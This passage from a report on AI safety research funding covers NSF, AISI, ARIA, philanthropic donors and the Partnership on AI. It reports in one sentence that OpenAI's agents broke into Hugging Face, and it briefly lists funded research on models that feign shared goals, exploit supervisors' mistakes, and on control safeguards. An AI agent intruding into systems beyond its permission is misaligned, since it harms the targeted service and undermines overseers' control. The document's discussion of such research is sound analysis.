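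The Stanford project also shows how hard it is to keep capability research out. More predictable training might let developers steer a model away from bad behavior, but the team will also test whether a change to the model's design makes training faster and improves performance. If it does, Dean and Larsen would count all of the project's compute as capability research. The project may still be worth funding, because most of its benefit to safety could depend on developers wanting to use the method.

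Canada's contribution is small. CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation that runs the grants for the country's AI safety institute, has committed $1 million. Brooks (2026) reports in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* that four Canadian projects will each receive up to $165,000 a year. If all four took the maximum, the money would last about 18 months.

When the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) announced the 60 grants, it said that applications for another round would open in the summer of 2026. By August its plans had changed, and *The Alignment Project* now describes a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely, though AISI expects to offer other academic grants. This makes planning difficult for universities, because a doctoral student usually needs at least three years of support. Professors who can't predict the next call for applications have good reason to keep alignment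 as a side project.

### Safeguarded AI

Another public body, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), funds Britain's most expensive programme, Safeguarded AI, which has £59 million and runs from mid-2024 to the end of 2027. ARIA backs ambitious research that others would be unlikely to fund.

The original plan was to deploy powerful AI only through a "gatekeeper". For a power grid, it would work roughly like this:

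1. Engineers write a mathematical model of the grid and a specification of what must not happen, such as a blackout.
2. An AI system designs a controller for the grid and produces a proof that the controller meets the specification.
3. A much simpler program checks the proof.
4. The operators use the controller only if the proof passes.

The operators would need to trust the specification and the model of the grid, but not trust or understand the AI that designed the controller. The model matters because a proof about an inaccurate one may not apply to the real grid.

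ARIA intended to give £18 million of the money to one non-profit to develop the machine learning for the gatekeeper. It selected applicants to spend three and a half months on detailed proposals, then cancelled the award. *Safeguarded AI*, programme director Ammann's May 2026 account of the new plan, says ARIA did so because general AI models had improved faster than expected and governments had become less likely to agree on a gatekeeper in time. ARIA moved the £18 million to mathematical tools that any AI system could use to prove its work correct.

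ARIA dropped a planned second phase of grants for uses such as energy grids and supply chains and focused on cybersecurity instead, but it let existing projects finish. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* now invites teams to work in eight-week cycles, building security software with machine-checked proofs while another team tries to break it.

ARIA's director could move almost a third of the budget within two years of the start, whereas NSF had fixed its amounts and rules before anyone applied. ARIA's freedom looks like an advantage in a subject that changes this fast. AI can now write very long computer-checked proofs, so the cancelled award for a special model to do this would probably have wasted money. But the teams that applied for it had spent months on their proposals and gained little from the work.

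The change also affects how much of the money counts as safety spending. The original plan was to make powerful AI safe to deploy, while the new one is largely to use AI to make other software secure. That protects people from AI-assisted attacks but does little to change what an AI system tries to do, so someone with a narrow definition of safety research might count all £59 million in 2024 and much less of it in 2026.

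ARIA's *Funded projects* shows that much of the theoretical work went to mathematicians and computer scientists at universities such as Oxford, Edinburgh, York and Pisa. Independent researchers and non-profit organisations also received grants.

### Money announced and money awarded

The table includes both announced amounts, which funders say they will spend, and awarded amounts, which have gone to named projects.

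| Programme | Who pays | Announced | Awarded | Period | Recipients | Topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | NSF and donors | $20 million | $10.9 million in the first round | Calls in 2023 and 2024 | US universities; 11 projects in the first round | Robots, vehicles, power systems, some generative AI |
| National AI Research Institutes, 2023 group | NSF and partners | $140 million | Seven institutes | From 2023 | Universities and partners | Trustworthy AI, cybersecurity, climate, the brain |
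| Systemic Safety Grants | AISI and UK research funders | Up to £200,000 per project | At most £4 million | 12 months | 20 projects | AI in public services and infrastructure |
| Challenge Fund | AISI | £5 million | No total published | From March 2025 | Universities and non-profits worldwide | Misuse, cyberattacks, safeguards |
| Alignment Project | Governments, companies and donors | £15 million, later £27 million | Over £27 million | First round 2025–26 | At least 60 projects | Alignment and control |
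| Canadian part of the Alignment Project | CIFAR and Canada's safety institute | $1 million (Canadian) | Four projects | From 2026 | Canadian researchers | Alignment |
| Safeguarded AI | ARIA | £59 million | Part still unallocated in May 2026 | Mid-2024 to end of 2027 | Mostly universities, some companies and non-profits | Mathematical proof, cybersecurity |

Adding up the rows would give a misleading total. Canada's grants are part of the Alignment Project, so its $1 million may already be counted in the £27 million. Under a narrow definition of safety research, most of the $140 million for the American institutes also wouldn't count.

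Headlines about government spending can be even more misleading. In October 2026 the British government set out around £600 million, mainly for defence against AI-related threats to health and security. The largest part goes to biosecurity, including £100 million for a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats and £65 million for countermeasures against pathogens, according to Reuters' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026). This spending could save many lives if someone used AI to make a weapon, but it would not make the AI less willing to help make one.

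The same package includes an extra £120 million for AISI, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. That is more than four times the Alignment Project's first round, but AISI also has to pay for staff, computing and tests of new models. Many of its more than 100 technical staff do safety research themselves, so the money may well pay for good research, but universities will get only what AISI chooses to pass on as grants.

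### Whether separate programmes change computer science

According to GovCIO Media, one of NSF's aims for Safe Learning-Enabled Systems was to give software development the safety culture that civil engineering already has. Stuart Russell makes the same comparison. A separate programme for safety research might help by drawing in researchers who would otherwise work on something else, or it might only pay safety specialists to continue their work.

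Most of the first grantees came from control theory and neighbouring fields. Control theorists were proving that machines stay within safe limits long before NSF offered them money for it. The grantees applied their methods to systems that learn, which is harder. But the programme had funded few specialists in language models and machine-learning theory, so Alur and his colleagues had to invite some to the 2025 workshop. The participants found that they had no single definition of safety. For some it meant keeping a machine out of certain states, and for others it meant resisting attackers or behaving in ways that people can understand.

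The workshop shows how a grant programme can have effects beyond the projects it funds. NSF required an annual meeting of grantees, and the organisers used this one to bring together groups that normally attend different conferences. They wrote a joint research agenda that would make safety a "first-class design objective" from the start. They also argued that government should pay for the work because companies find it hard to make money from safety. Economists have made the same argument, but the people making it here hoped to receive the grants.

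The Alignment Project is better evidence that money can attract newcomers. Economists such as Bergemann and Morris already had successful careers outside AI alignment, and people at 466 institutions applied. Some applicants may have relabeled work they were already doing. AISI's Challenge Fund tries to prevent this by asking for research that would not happen without the grant, but only the applicant knows whether that is true.

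Most of the 2026 safety papers at the main conferences had no known link to a specialised safety organisation or funder, which suggests that separate funding was not the main cause of the growth in safety research there. Researchers probably responded more to the arrival of powerful language models, which gave them something to study. However, an ordinary NSF grant may not have counted as such a link, so public money could have played a larger role than these figures suggest.

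NSF could also have put safety into its general AI programmes, for instance by asking every applicant who builds a learning system to write the four safety sections. This would have reached hundreds of projects a year and cost little in grants, but reviewers who know nothing about safety would have had to judge the sections. The separate programme reached far fewer people, but all of them had to test their claims.

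A fair test of whether grants change what researchers do would compare people who narrowly won one with people who narrowly missed. The Alignment Project, with 60 winners and 41 rejected applicants from its shortlist, is large enough for a rough version. If the winners and their students are publishing much more safety research than the rejected group in five years, including work the grant didn't pay for, the programme will have changed some careers. If both groups are publishing about the same amount, AISI will mostly have paid for research that would have happened anyway.

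## Donors' grants and their dependence on AI fortunes

Private donors began paying universities for AI safety research eight years before the NSF opened a programme for it. The largest of them, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, nearly 30 times the size of Britain's Alignment Project. Most of its money has come from one fortune made at Facebook. Many people expect larger sums to follow, but those depend on the value of AI companies.

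### The 2015 grants

In January 2015, around the time of the open letter on robust and beneficial AI, Elon Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million for a grants programme. Most of it was for technical research and the rest for work in fields such as law, economics and ethics, according to CSER (2015), a Cambridge research centre that Musk advised.

About 300 teams applied for a total of roughly $100 million, according to *AI grant results* by Max Tegmark (2015), the president of the Future of Life Institute. Reviewers invited about a quarter of them to write full proposals. The institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* named 37 winners, who would share about $7 million. About one applicant in eight succeeded, and the grants came to about 7 percent of the money requested.

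The largest grant, $1.5 million, was for a centre at Oxford under Nick Bostrom to study AI policy. The other 36 projects received an average of about $150,000. Thomas Dietterich of Oregon State University would study how a system can act cautiously in situations its designers never thought of. Teams at Berkeley and Oxford worked on learning what people want by watching what they do. Other projects studied legal liability, autonomous weapons and the effects of AI on the economy.

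Musk provided $6 million for this round, which the institute had to distribute at $2 million a year for three years. Projects lasting only a year or two would have left some of the later money unspent. Open Philanthropy, then a project of the charity evaluator GiveWell, added $1,186,000 and encouraged some applicants to spread their work over a longer period.

GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) openly describes what went wrong in the grant competition. Reviewers had advised finalists that proposals under $100,000 had a better chance, and universities could take no more than 15 percent for overheads. Several applicants considered withdrawing because the money hardly justified the effort of applying. Open Philanthropy thought this might have put off some strong teams and might be partly why deep learning was "somewhat under-represented" among the winners. If so, the funding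 limits discouraged research on the method behind all of today's frontier models.

The field was also very small. One of the people who decided Open Philanthropy's contribution was a research associate at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and five applicants had ties to the institute. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, helped Open Philanthropy review the first-round applications. One of the winners, Paul Christiano, later helped develop training from human feedback, and he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September 2026. The programme clearly found some of the right people early, though the grant may not have changed Christiano's career.

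### Coefficient Giving's growth

Open Philanthropy's early safety grants went mainly to research centres and to training new researchers. In 2016 it gave about $5.6 million to start Stuart Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. In 2019 it gave $250,000 to a student project that became MATS, a programme in which experienced researchers supervise newcomers. According to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), the first MATS group had five fellows and no permanent full-time staff. MATS now takes several groups a year, each of about 100 people, and reports that more than 80 percent of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security.

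For a while, Open Philanthropy spent less on technical research than its wealth allowed. Peter Favaloro, one of its grantmakers, wrote that a shortage of technical grantmakers had held this work back for a year or two. But when his team looked for opportunities it had missed, it found surprisingly few excellent projects that were ready for funding.

Better models changed this, because researchers could now run experiments on systems that actually misbehaved. Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* invited proposals in 2025. Its list of research areas included models that pretend to share their developers' goals, models that exploit mistakes by human supervisors, and ways to detect bad behavior from a model's internal workings. It also included tests of control, or safeguards against misaligned models. Delaney and colleagues had found no company papers on this in 2024, so Open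 Philanthropy was filling a gap in company research.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical safety research | $46 million | $157 million | No separate figure |
| Technical safety, security and fieldbuilding together | $168 million | $351 million | Over $1 billion expected |

(Fieldbuilding means recruiting and training people. The $46 million covers more than the $12 million that Transformer counted for alignment and oversight projects in the same year.)

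The 2025 money for technical research went to more than 200 grants, or less than $800,000 each on average. In 2026 the grants became much larger. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports commitments of $352 million in August alone, slightly more than in the whole of 2025. It describes four of the year's grants:

| Recipient | Amount | Period | Purpose |
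|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving | $160 million | Not stated | Alignment research |
| Redwood Research | Over $70 million | Two years | Control and alignment research |
| Epoch AI | $68 million | Three years | Data on AI progress and its economics |
| An institute planned by the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman | $10 million at first | Not stated | Drawing leading mathematicians into safety research |

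These four grants total about $308 million, nearly a third of what Coefficient expects to commit in the year. Coefficient doesn't break down its total by type of recipient, but the three largest grants all went to specialised organisations outside universities. The 2015 programme, by contrast, was meant to bring mainstream academics into the subject. If a donor builds institutes it chooses itself, safety research can grow quickly without becoming an ordinary part of anyone else's budget.

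The totals are commitments, so they overstate how fast annual spending is rising. For example, all of Redwood's $70 million counts toward 2026, although Redwood will spend it over two years.

### Other donors and the trouble with adding them up

Schmidt Sciences, funded by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, gave about $10 million to 27 safety projects in 2025. It concentrates on academic research, so its approach is closer to the NSF's than Coefficient's is, although most of its AI money goes to purposes other than safety.

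The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes money mainly from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. In 2025 it made 89 grants totaling about $35 million. Several advisers each estimate how useful each additional dollar would be to each applicant, and software combines their estimates into a proposed division of the money. An applicant with one enthusiastic adviser can therefore do well even if the others are unimpressed, which is harder under a system that averages reviewers' scores.

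Longview Philanthropy, which mostly advises rich donors on where to give, directed more than $60 million in 2025. Adding this to the figures for Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund gives about $456 million, but that sum may count some money twice. An adviser and the donor it advises may both report the same grant, and donors also give money to other grantmakers. If one fund gives $10 million to another, which passes $8 million on to researchers, the two can truthfully report grants of $18 million together, although researchers have received only $8 million.

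Estimates for 2026 also need projections. Longview's running total rose from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million in June, so doubling the increase gives about $350 million for the year. That might be right, but a few large gifts could easily have raised the first-half total. Adding such a projection to Coefficient's expected commitments and to grants others have already paid gives a figure in the billions that doesn't correspond to what researchers have to spend in any one year.

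### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation is wealthy enough to become a far larger donor than Coefficient. It is the non-profit that kept control of OpenAI when the company restructured in October 2025. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a New York Times report on the foundation's first tax filing since then. At the end of 2025 the foundation's stake was worth about $167 billion, with $140.2 billion in equity and $26.8 billion in rights to more shares. It had about $14 million on hand at the start of that year.

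In 2025 the foundation gave about $41 million to more than 200 organisations, or 0.025 percent of its year-end assets. Nearly all of this was a single $40.5 million round for non-profits. The Hill's *OpenAI awards $40.5M to a wide range of nonprofits* reports that the foundation had committed $25 billion to health research and "AI resilience", meaning ways to reduce the risks of AI, but had not said how quickly it would grant the money.

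In March 2026 the foundation pledged to distribute $1 billion over the next year for life sciences, jobs, AI resilience and community programmes, compared with $7.6 million in 2024 (Griffin, 2026, *OpenAI Foundation Pledges $1 Billion in Grants*). By early December it had approved $1 billion in commitments over eight months and paid out several hundred million, according to *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (IT之家, 2026), a Chinese report on the same filing.

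IT之家 gives no breakdown of the $1 billion, so it is unclear how much is for safety research. OpenAI Foundation's *Resilience in the age of AI* divides its resilience work into biosecurity, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models and the effects of AI on young people. Under a narrow definition, only the third is safety research. If the foundation divided the $1 billion evenly among the four programmes, and the resilience money evenly among those four areas, model safety would get $62.5 million, but there is no particular reason to expect an even split.

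The model safety programme is also new. OpenAI Foundation's job advertisement *Program Officer, AI Model Safety* is for a "founding grantmaker" to support independent testing, industry standards and research on interpreting, aligning and controlling models. Some of the foundation's best-documented grants have little to do with this work. OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) announced $50 million in October for 163 local service groups, arts organisations and newsrooms that want to explore AI. A legal aid office in California, for example, will use AI to help with intake. These grants may do a good deal for the people they serve, but including them in a safety total would mean including every grant about AI.

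### Where $40 billion a year comes from

In a September 2026 interview, Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, described new giving "in the ballpark of $40-ish billion dollars a year" (Smith, 2026, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*). The figure covers American philanthropy as a whole, including global health and animal welfare, so it isn't a forecast for AI safety. It would be four or five times what the Gates Foundation spends, but would add only about 6.5 percent to total American giving, which was $617.2 billion in 2025 (Fortune, 2026).

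The estimate comes from an essay by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe. She expected planned share sales by Anthropic and OpenAI to create about $370 billion in philanthropic assets. If donors spend 10 percent of that each year, they will give $37 billion a year. Both the asset total and the spending rate could easily be wrong. The table shows how the estimate changes if donors spend more slowly, or if the companies turn out to be worth half as much.

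| Share of assets given each year | With $370 billion in assets | With $185 billion in assets |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $37 billion | $18.5 billion |
| 5% | $18.5 billion | $9.3 billion |
| 1.5% | $5.6 billion | $2.8 billion |

The lower rates are realistic. In Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, a conversation with Berger in July, the Stanford political theorist Rob Reich points out that rich people have tended to give away only 1 to 1.5 percent a year. Private foundations must pay out 5 percent. The OpenAI Foundation is legally a public charity, so this rule doesn't apply to it, though Berger suspects it eventually will. If it did, the foundation would have to give more than $8 billion a year.

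Many of Anthropic's newly rich employees may use donor-advised funds, which give donors an immediate tax deduction and set no deadline for passing the money on. Berger is less worried about these funds because he believes they pay out around 20 percent a year on average. Reich replies that an average can hide many accounts that pay out almost nothing.

Reich also says that donors might spend faster than 10 percent if they believe AI will bring either catastrophe or abundance within ten years, because money saved for later would then be much less useful. People at AI companies are more likely than most to believe this, but nobody knows whether they will act on it.

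If a tenth of the new money went to AI safety, that would be between $280 million and $3.7 billion a year, based on the table. The low figure is less than Coefficient alone committed in 2025, and the high one is close to Epoch AI's estimate of what Anthropic spent on research compute that year. A university or non-profit could not sensibly hire people based on a forecast this wide.

AI safety researchers have already seen the risk of relying on a new fortune. In 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, along with a fund through which its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had promised money for AI safety and other causes. The fund's staff resigned and warned that it would probably be unable to honour many of its grants. Semafor's *Tech IPOs set up windfall for effective-altruist philanthropy* (2026) describes effective altruism, the charitable movement Bankman-Fried championed, as still reckoning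 with the collapse. He was convicted of fraud, but an ordinary fall in share prices could also leave researchers without promised grants.

### Redwood Research and the independence of donors

Donors can fund work that companies and governments may not. In November 2025, Coefficient gave $36 million to Redwood Research, a non-profit laboratory known for its work on AI control. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI asked Redwood to help investigate. Berger says that groups like Redwood "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support". He also thinks that government institutes have had trouble keeping staff and that companies shouldn't be left to regulate themselves.

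In *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, Stan (2026) uses the same case to argue that independent scrutiny of AI companies is becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations". If investors lose faith in the companies, the people who examine them may lose their funding.

Future grants do seem to depend on AI fortunes, but Redwood's existing grant depends on them less. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna have provided most of the $7 billion that Coefficient has given away so far. In 2025 Coefficient directed over $1 billion, of which a little over $200 million came from donors other than Good Ventures, the couple's foundation. Redwood could therefore have received its $36 million even if neither Anthropic nor OpenAI ever sold shares to the public. The dependence will grow if gifts from Anthropic's employees replace this money or add greatly to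 it.

One advantage of linking safety funding to AI valuations is that if AI becomes more powerful and more profitable, donors will have more to give just as the risks grow. But share prices could fall because customers won't pay enough for AI, or because cheap rivals take the profits, while the models stay as dangerous as before. Safety groups would then have to lay off staff before their work was finished.

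Donors can reduce this danger by selling shares early, holding other investments, and paying multi-year grants in advance. A fall in share prices next year would reduce the value of a pledged percentage of a shareholding, but not of a three-year grant that has already been paid. The OpenAI Foundation may find it harder to diversify than most donors because its stake is so large and is tied to its role in controlling the company.

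Dependence could also affect what donors fund. Evidence that frontier models are unsafe might lead to rules that slow the companies down and lower the value of their shares, so a donor who owns those shares could lose money if the research succeeds. The donor might support it anyway, since people who give their fortunes away presumably care less about money than most investors. But the OpenAI Foundation would be paying for independent tests of products from a company it controls, and outsiders could reasonably ask who decides which tests to fund.

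The overlaps already exist on a smaller scale. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a critical blog post, notes that Tallinn led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021 and is also the main funder of SaferAI, which rates AI companies' safety. It adds that an Anthropic researcher advises SaferAI on its methods. The post acknowledges that SaferAI has downgraded companies' ratings, which is some evidence against favoritism. It objects that no regulator requires SaferAI to disclose these ties, whereas a regulator in medicine would.

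Berger told Smith that Coefficient is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation" and has less personal stake in the rivalry between the companies. Coefficient's older Facebook money partly supports that claim. The claim would be more convincing if donors published their AI holdings next to their grants, so readers could check which grants might affect the value of those holdings.

Reich's objection is broader and would apply even to a donor with no AI shares. He thinks large-scale giving needs public scrutiny because it uses private wealth, helped by tax subsidies, to influence public life. He would have donors pay for long experiments and then ask governments to take over the ones that work. Berger doesn't think every gift needs this kind of public justification. He argues that governments and markets both neglect many public goods, including some that mainly help people who can't vote on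 them. For AI safety, the two views may differ little in practice. Donors funded the research when hardly anyone else would, and public programmes such as the NSF's and the Alignment Project came later, partly with donors' money.

### How fast money can be spent well

Coefficient committed nearly three times as much to AI safety in 2026 as in 2025, but the number of good researchers can't triple in a year. If it spends the extra $650 million over two years and each researcher costs $400,000 a year, the money would pay for about 800 more people. If MATS trains 200 people a year and 80 percent stay in the field, it would need five years to supply them.

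Experienced researchers are scarcer still. MATS accepts only 4 to 7 percent of applicants, so plenty of people want to join the field, but each newcomer needs a supervisor. Berger writes that some people Coefficient tries to recruit could earn millions of dollars a year doing safety work at big AI companies. Coefficient now encourages its grantees to pay more. Higher pay can bring in people from other fields, but it can also just move a safety researcher from a company to a non-profit, which adds no one to the field. Such a move might still be worthwhile if the researcher gains the freedom to publish.

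Compute is the easiest thing to spend more on, since a laboratory can buy more chip time without hiring anyone. Coefficient has been asking its grantees to consider larger compute budgets, among other things. How much this helps depends on whether a lack of experiments or a lack of ideas limits safety research, the same uncertainty as in Gan's model.

Grantmakers are in short supply too. Coefficient says its staff's time is the main limit on its work, so it now makes bigger grants with less review. A typical grant needs approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Tsimerman's $10 million came through 12 days after the first conversation, compared with the NSF's target of six months.

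Big grants save donors time because investigating a $160 million proposal takes far less than 160 times as long as investigating one for $1 million. They also make each mistake more expensive. In a study of philanthropy aimed at extreme AI risks, Campos and Schiff list a lack of feedback loops among its problems. A donor who can't tell whether the research prevented anything may keep funding a weak organisation for years, and a larger budget lets the donor do so on a larger scale.

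Grantmakers can also create projects where none exist, by writing a plan for a new organisation and looking for someone to run it. *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* calls this active grantmaking. Berger says it takes far more work per dollar at first but can be worthwhile, because a new organisation may be able to use much larger sums in a few years. In March he warned that Coefficient's AI giving might not rise much in 2026 if it chose active grantmaking. By the autumn Coefficient was doing both, and had started Project Tailwind to find founders for ambitious safety projects, especially among people now working at AI companies.

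Coefficient is hurrying because it thinks organisations need time to hire and plan, so a dollar now is worth more to them than a dollar in two years, particularly if powerful AI arrives soon. It also wants the field to be large enough to use the new AI fortunes when they come. That is sensible if the fortunes come, but if they don't, Coefficient will have encouraged its grantees to take on salaries and compute bills that few other donors could afford.

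## The Partnership on AI

Rival companies can also fund safety work together, which in principle is a good way to supply a public good because they share the cost. The best-known early attempt is the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that several large technology companies set up in 2016. It spends about $8 million a year, nearly all of it on its own staff, meetings and reports. Companies have changed some practices in line with its guidance, but the Partnership has funded very little outside research.

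### How it began

Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft announced the Partnership on AI on September 28, 2016. DeepMind, which Google owned, was also a founder and supplied Google's representative on the board. Parloff (2016), in *AI Partnership Launched by Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM, and Microsoft*, reported that the partnership would conduct research and recommend best practices on subjects including ethics, fairness, privacy, cooperation between people and AI systems, and the "trustworthiness, reliability and robustness" of the technology. It would also try to improve public understanding of AI but did not intend to lobby governments.

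Most definitions of safety research include reliability and robustness, so safety was one of the partnership's subjects from the start. But the companies did not specify an amount for research or offer grants. Parloff thought they were at least partly trying to calm public fears about AI, and a company might well pay for that even if it produced no research.

Apple joined in January 2017. That October the partnership hired its first executive director, Terah Lyons, who had advised the US government's chief technology officer. ProPublica's *Partnership On Ai To Benefit People And Society*, which collects the organisation's tax filings, lists Mustafa Suleyman of DeepMind and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, among the first directors. The partnership's published lists of partners for 2023, 2024 and 2025 include OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft, but not Anthropic, which Amodei later co-founded.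 The partnership therefore includes most of the leading American developers, but Anthropic, one of the most important, is not party to any norm the partners agree on.

### An evenly divided board

The Partnership on AI's bylaws require equal numbers of directors from companies and non-profit organisations, according to its *Transparency and Governance*. At the start, six non-profit directors joined the six from companies, and Google and DeepMind took turns in one seat. The board approves the general strategy and decides which organisations may become partners. Directors have no say over the findings of individual projects, a rule meant to stop a company from blocking a recommendation that would cost it money.

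The board's balance between companies and non-profits depends on how one classifies OpenAI. *Meeting the Moment* (2024), the Partnership on AI's annual report for 2023, lists 14 directors. Seven came from Apple, Amazon, DeepMind, IBM, Intel, Meta and Microsoft. The other seven included one from the BBC and one from OpenAI, so the two sides were equal only if OpenAI counted as a non-profit. The partnership listed OpenAI among its civil society partners, and a non-profit controlled OpenAI at the time. But OpenAI sold AI models and had much the same commercial interest in the rules for them as Google had. If OpenAI were counted as a company, the companies would have had eight seats to six.

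Funders also sit on both the corporate and nonprofit sides of the board. The founding vice-chair came from the MacArthur Foundation, which has supported the partnership since 2017. A director from the Ford Foundation, another funder, joined in 2024.

In 2023, the Partnership on AI had 119 partners: 19 companies, 26 academic organizations and 74 civil society organizations. Companies provide a much larger share of the money than their share of the partners.

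### Income and spending

ProPublica's figures cover every year from 2017 to 2024:

| Year | Income | Spending | Net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | $7.5 million | $0.8 million | $6.6 million |
| 2018 | $10.2 million | $3.0 million | $13.9 million |
| 2019 | $6.1 million | $7.2 million | $12.8 million |
| 2020 | $7.7 million | $8.5 million | $12.0 million |
| 2021 | $6.0 million | $8.5 million | $9.6 million |
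| 2022 | $6.6 million | $8.0 million | $8.1 million |
| 2023 | $6.5 million | $8.0 million | $6.6 million |
| 2024 | $9.0 million | $8.4 million | $7.2 million |

The founding companies gave multi-year grants, and the partnership saved most of the early money because it had hardly any staff. It then spent more than it received for five years in a row, using a little over half of its savings. Its income over the eight years was about $60 million.

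The Partnership on AI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2026) lists its 2024 income as $9,023,889. That includes $523,230 in rent, apparently from subletting part of its office, for which it paid $637,513 that year. Contributions were $8.4 million, which is a better measure of what funders gave.

Companies supplied 80 percent of the partnership's 2024 income (roughly $7.2 million) and foundations 14 percent (roughly $1.3 million), according to the Partnership on AI's *Principles to Practice* (2025). For 2025, its *PAI annual report 2025* (2026) puts companies at 53 percent and foundations at 47 percent. The partnership therefore depended less on companies in 2025, but the report gives no total, so it is unclear whether the partnership had more to spend. If total income stayed at $9 million, company funding fell by about a third, to $4.8 million. If companies gave as much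 as in 2024, foundations gave about $6.4 million and total income rose to $13.6 million.

The MacArthur Foundation's *Partnership on Artificial Intelligence to Benefit People and Society* lists five grants since 2017, totaling $3.3 million. Four were for general operations, and the fifth, for $5,000, paid for an event on ethics at the 2019 NeurIPS conference. An older list of funders from the Partnership on AI also includes Luminate, Pivotal Ventures and the Ford, Knight and Sloan foundations. More recently, the Partnership announced a $500,000 grant from Humanity AI, a group of foundations that plans to spend $500 million over five years.

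No single contributor seems to dominate the Partnership on AI's funding. Its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2023), which covers 2020, lists 14 unnamed contributors who gave almost all of that year's donations. Half gave exactly $400,000 each, and the largest gave $1.1 million, or 15 percent of the total. The Partnership could have survived the loss of any one of them, though with difficulty, but losing several companies at once would have been much more serious.

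### Grants to outside researchers

The partnership made no grants in 2024. It spent $5.8 million, or 69 percent of its budget, on its 28 employees. It assigned $6.4 million to its programmes, including the pay of the people who run them.

The Partnership on AI had made some grants earlier. It reported paying out $127,500 in 2019 and $222,869 in 2020, when grants were 2.6 percent of its spending. Even if all of this went to outside research, the two-year total is less than half the maximum award for one of the smaller projects in the NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme.

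The partnership's entire budget is also tiny next to its members' own research spending. Meta reported about $43.9 billion in research and development costs for 2024. At that rate, it spends the partnership's annual budget in about an hour and 40 minutes. The comparison is a little unfair because much of Meta's total has nothing to do with AI. But OpenAI's £5.6 million contribution to the UK's Alignment Project is purely for AI research, and it is about as much as all companies together gave the partnership in 2024.

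A contribution of $400,000 might pay for one AI researcher for a year, so companies can belong to the partnership without noticeably changing their research budgets. This may partly explain why so many have joined.

### Guidance for releasing foundation models

The Partnership on AI's main work on frontier safety is its *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*. Foundation models are large, general-purpose models on which companies build other products. The partnership started work on the guidance with a workshop in April 2023, set up a working group in July and launched the guidance in October, with advice from more than 50 experts and model developers.

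The guidance's recommendations depend on the type of model and how a company releases it. A company that keeps a model on its own computers can watch for misuse and cut off users, but it can do neither once anyone can download the model. In 2024 the Partnership on AI therefore held a workshop on open models with GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It then mapped the chain of organisations between a model's developer and its users, looking for points where someone could still intervene. For example, a website that hosts models could remove a version that someone had altered to produce abusive images, even though the developer no longer controlled it.

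The partnership reported more than ten endorsements of the guidance and three citations in partners' own work. Endorsements are weak evidence that a company has changed anything, and the two the partnership printed in its annual report came from people close to it. Joelle Pineau, who led AI research at Meta, was vice-chair of the partnership's board. Esha Bhandari of the American Civil Liberties Union was on its steering committee for safety-critical AI and joined the board the following year.

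In 2025, the Partnership on AI published a progress report on how developers document the effects of their models after release, and why this is difficult. A study like this is more useful than a list of supporters because it can show when companies have not done what they endorsed.

Governments may be a more important audience. The Partnership on AI says that US agencies including the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the State Department and the Department of Labor cited its work in 2024. It also worked on the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which helps companies comply with the EU's AI Act. Voluntary advice can gain legal force this way, though a citation alone doesn't show that an agency changed its policy.

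This work has taken the partnership well beyond what it planned in 2016, and shaping policy has become one of its main activities. It can still say that it doesn't lobby. It reported no spending on lobbying in 2020, and US tax law defines lobbying by charities as attempts to influence legislation, which doesn't include advice to regulators.

### The synthetic media framework

The evidence of adoption is better for *Responsible Practices for Synthetic Media*, which the partnership launched in February 2023. The framework covers images, sound and video that AI has made or altered. The partnership says more than 50 organisations helped develop it. Ten signed up at the launch, and it had 18 supporters by the end of the year, including the BBC, Google, Meta, OpenAI and TikTok.

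The framework has separate recommendations on consent, disclosure and transparency for those who build the tools, those who create media with them and those who distribute the results. If an advertiser uses a company's software to clone an actor's voice for a video ad, for instance, the software company might check that the actor agreed, the advertiser might tell viewers that the voice is artificial, and the platform might label the video.

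Supporters also had to write case studies of how they applied the framework. The Partnership on AI published 16 in 2024, in two groups. The first covered transparency, consent, and harmful and responsible uses, and the second covered ways of telling audiences directly that AI had made or changed something. Google and two civil society organisations, Meedan and Code for Africa, supplied the last round in 2025.

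Requiring companies to describe a real case makes the framework stronger than a simple pledge, because each company must at least find one and others can learn from it. But each organisation wrote about its own conduct and could choose a flattering example. We can't tell from the case studies what share of AI-generated videos on a platform carry a label, or whether viewers notice it. An outside audit of a random sample would answer the first question.

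The partnership also reports a change in how OpenAI treats people who do low-paid work on training data. OpenAI committed to the partnership's guidelines for hiring them when it developed GPT-4. This is a specific commitment by a frontier company, although it concerns working conditions more than model safety.

### The AI Incident Database and SafeLife

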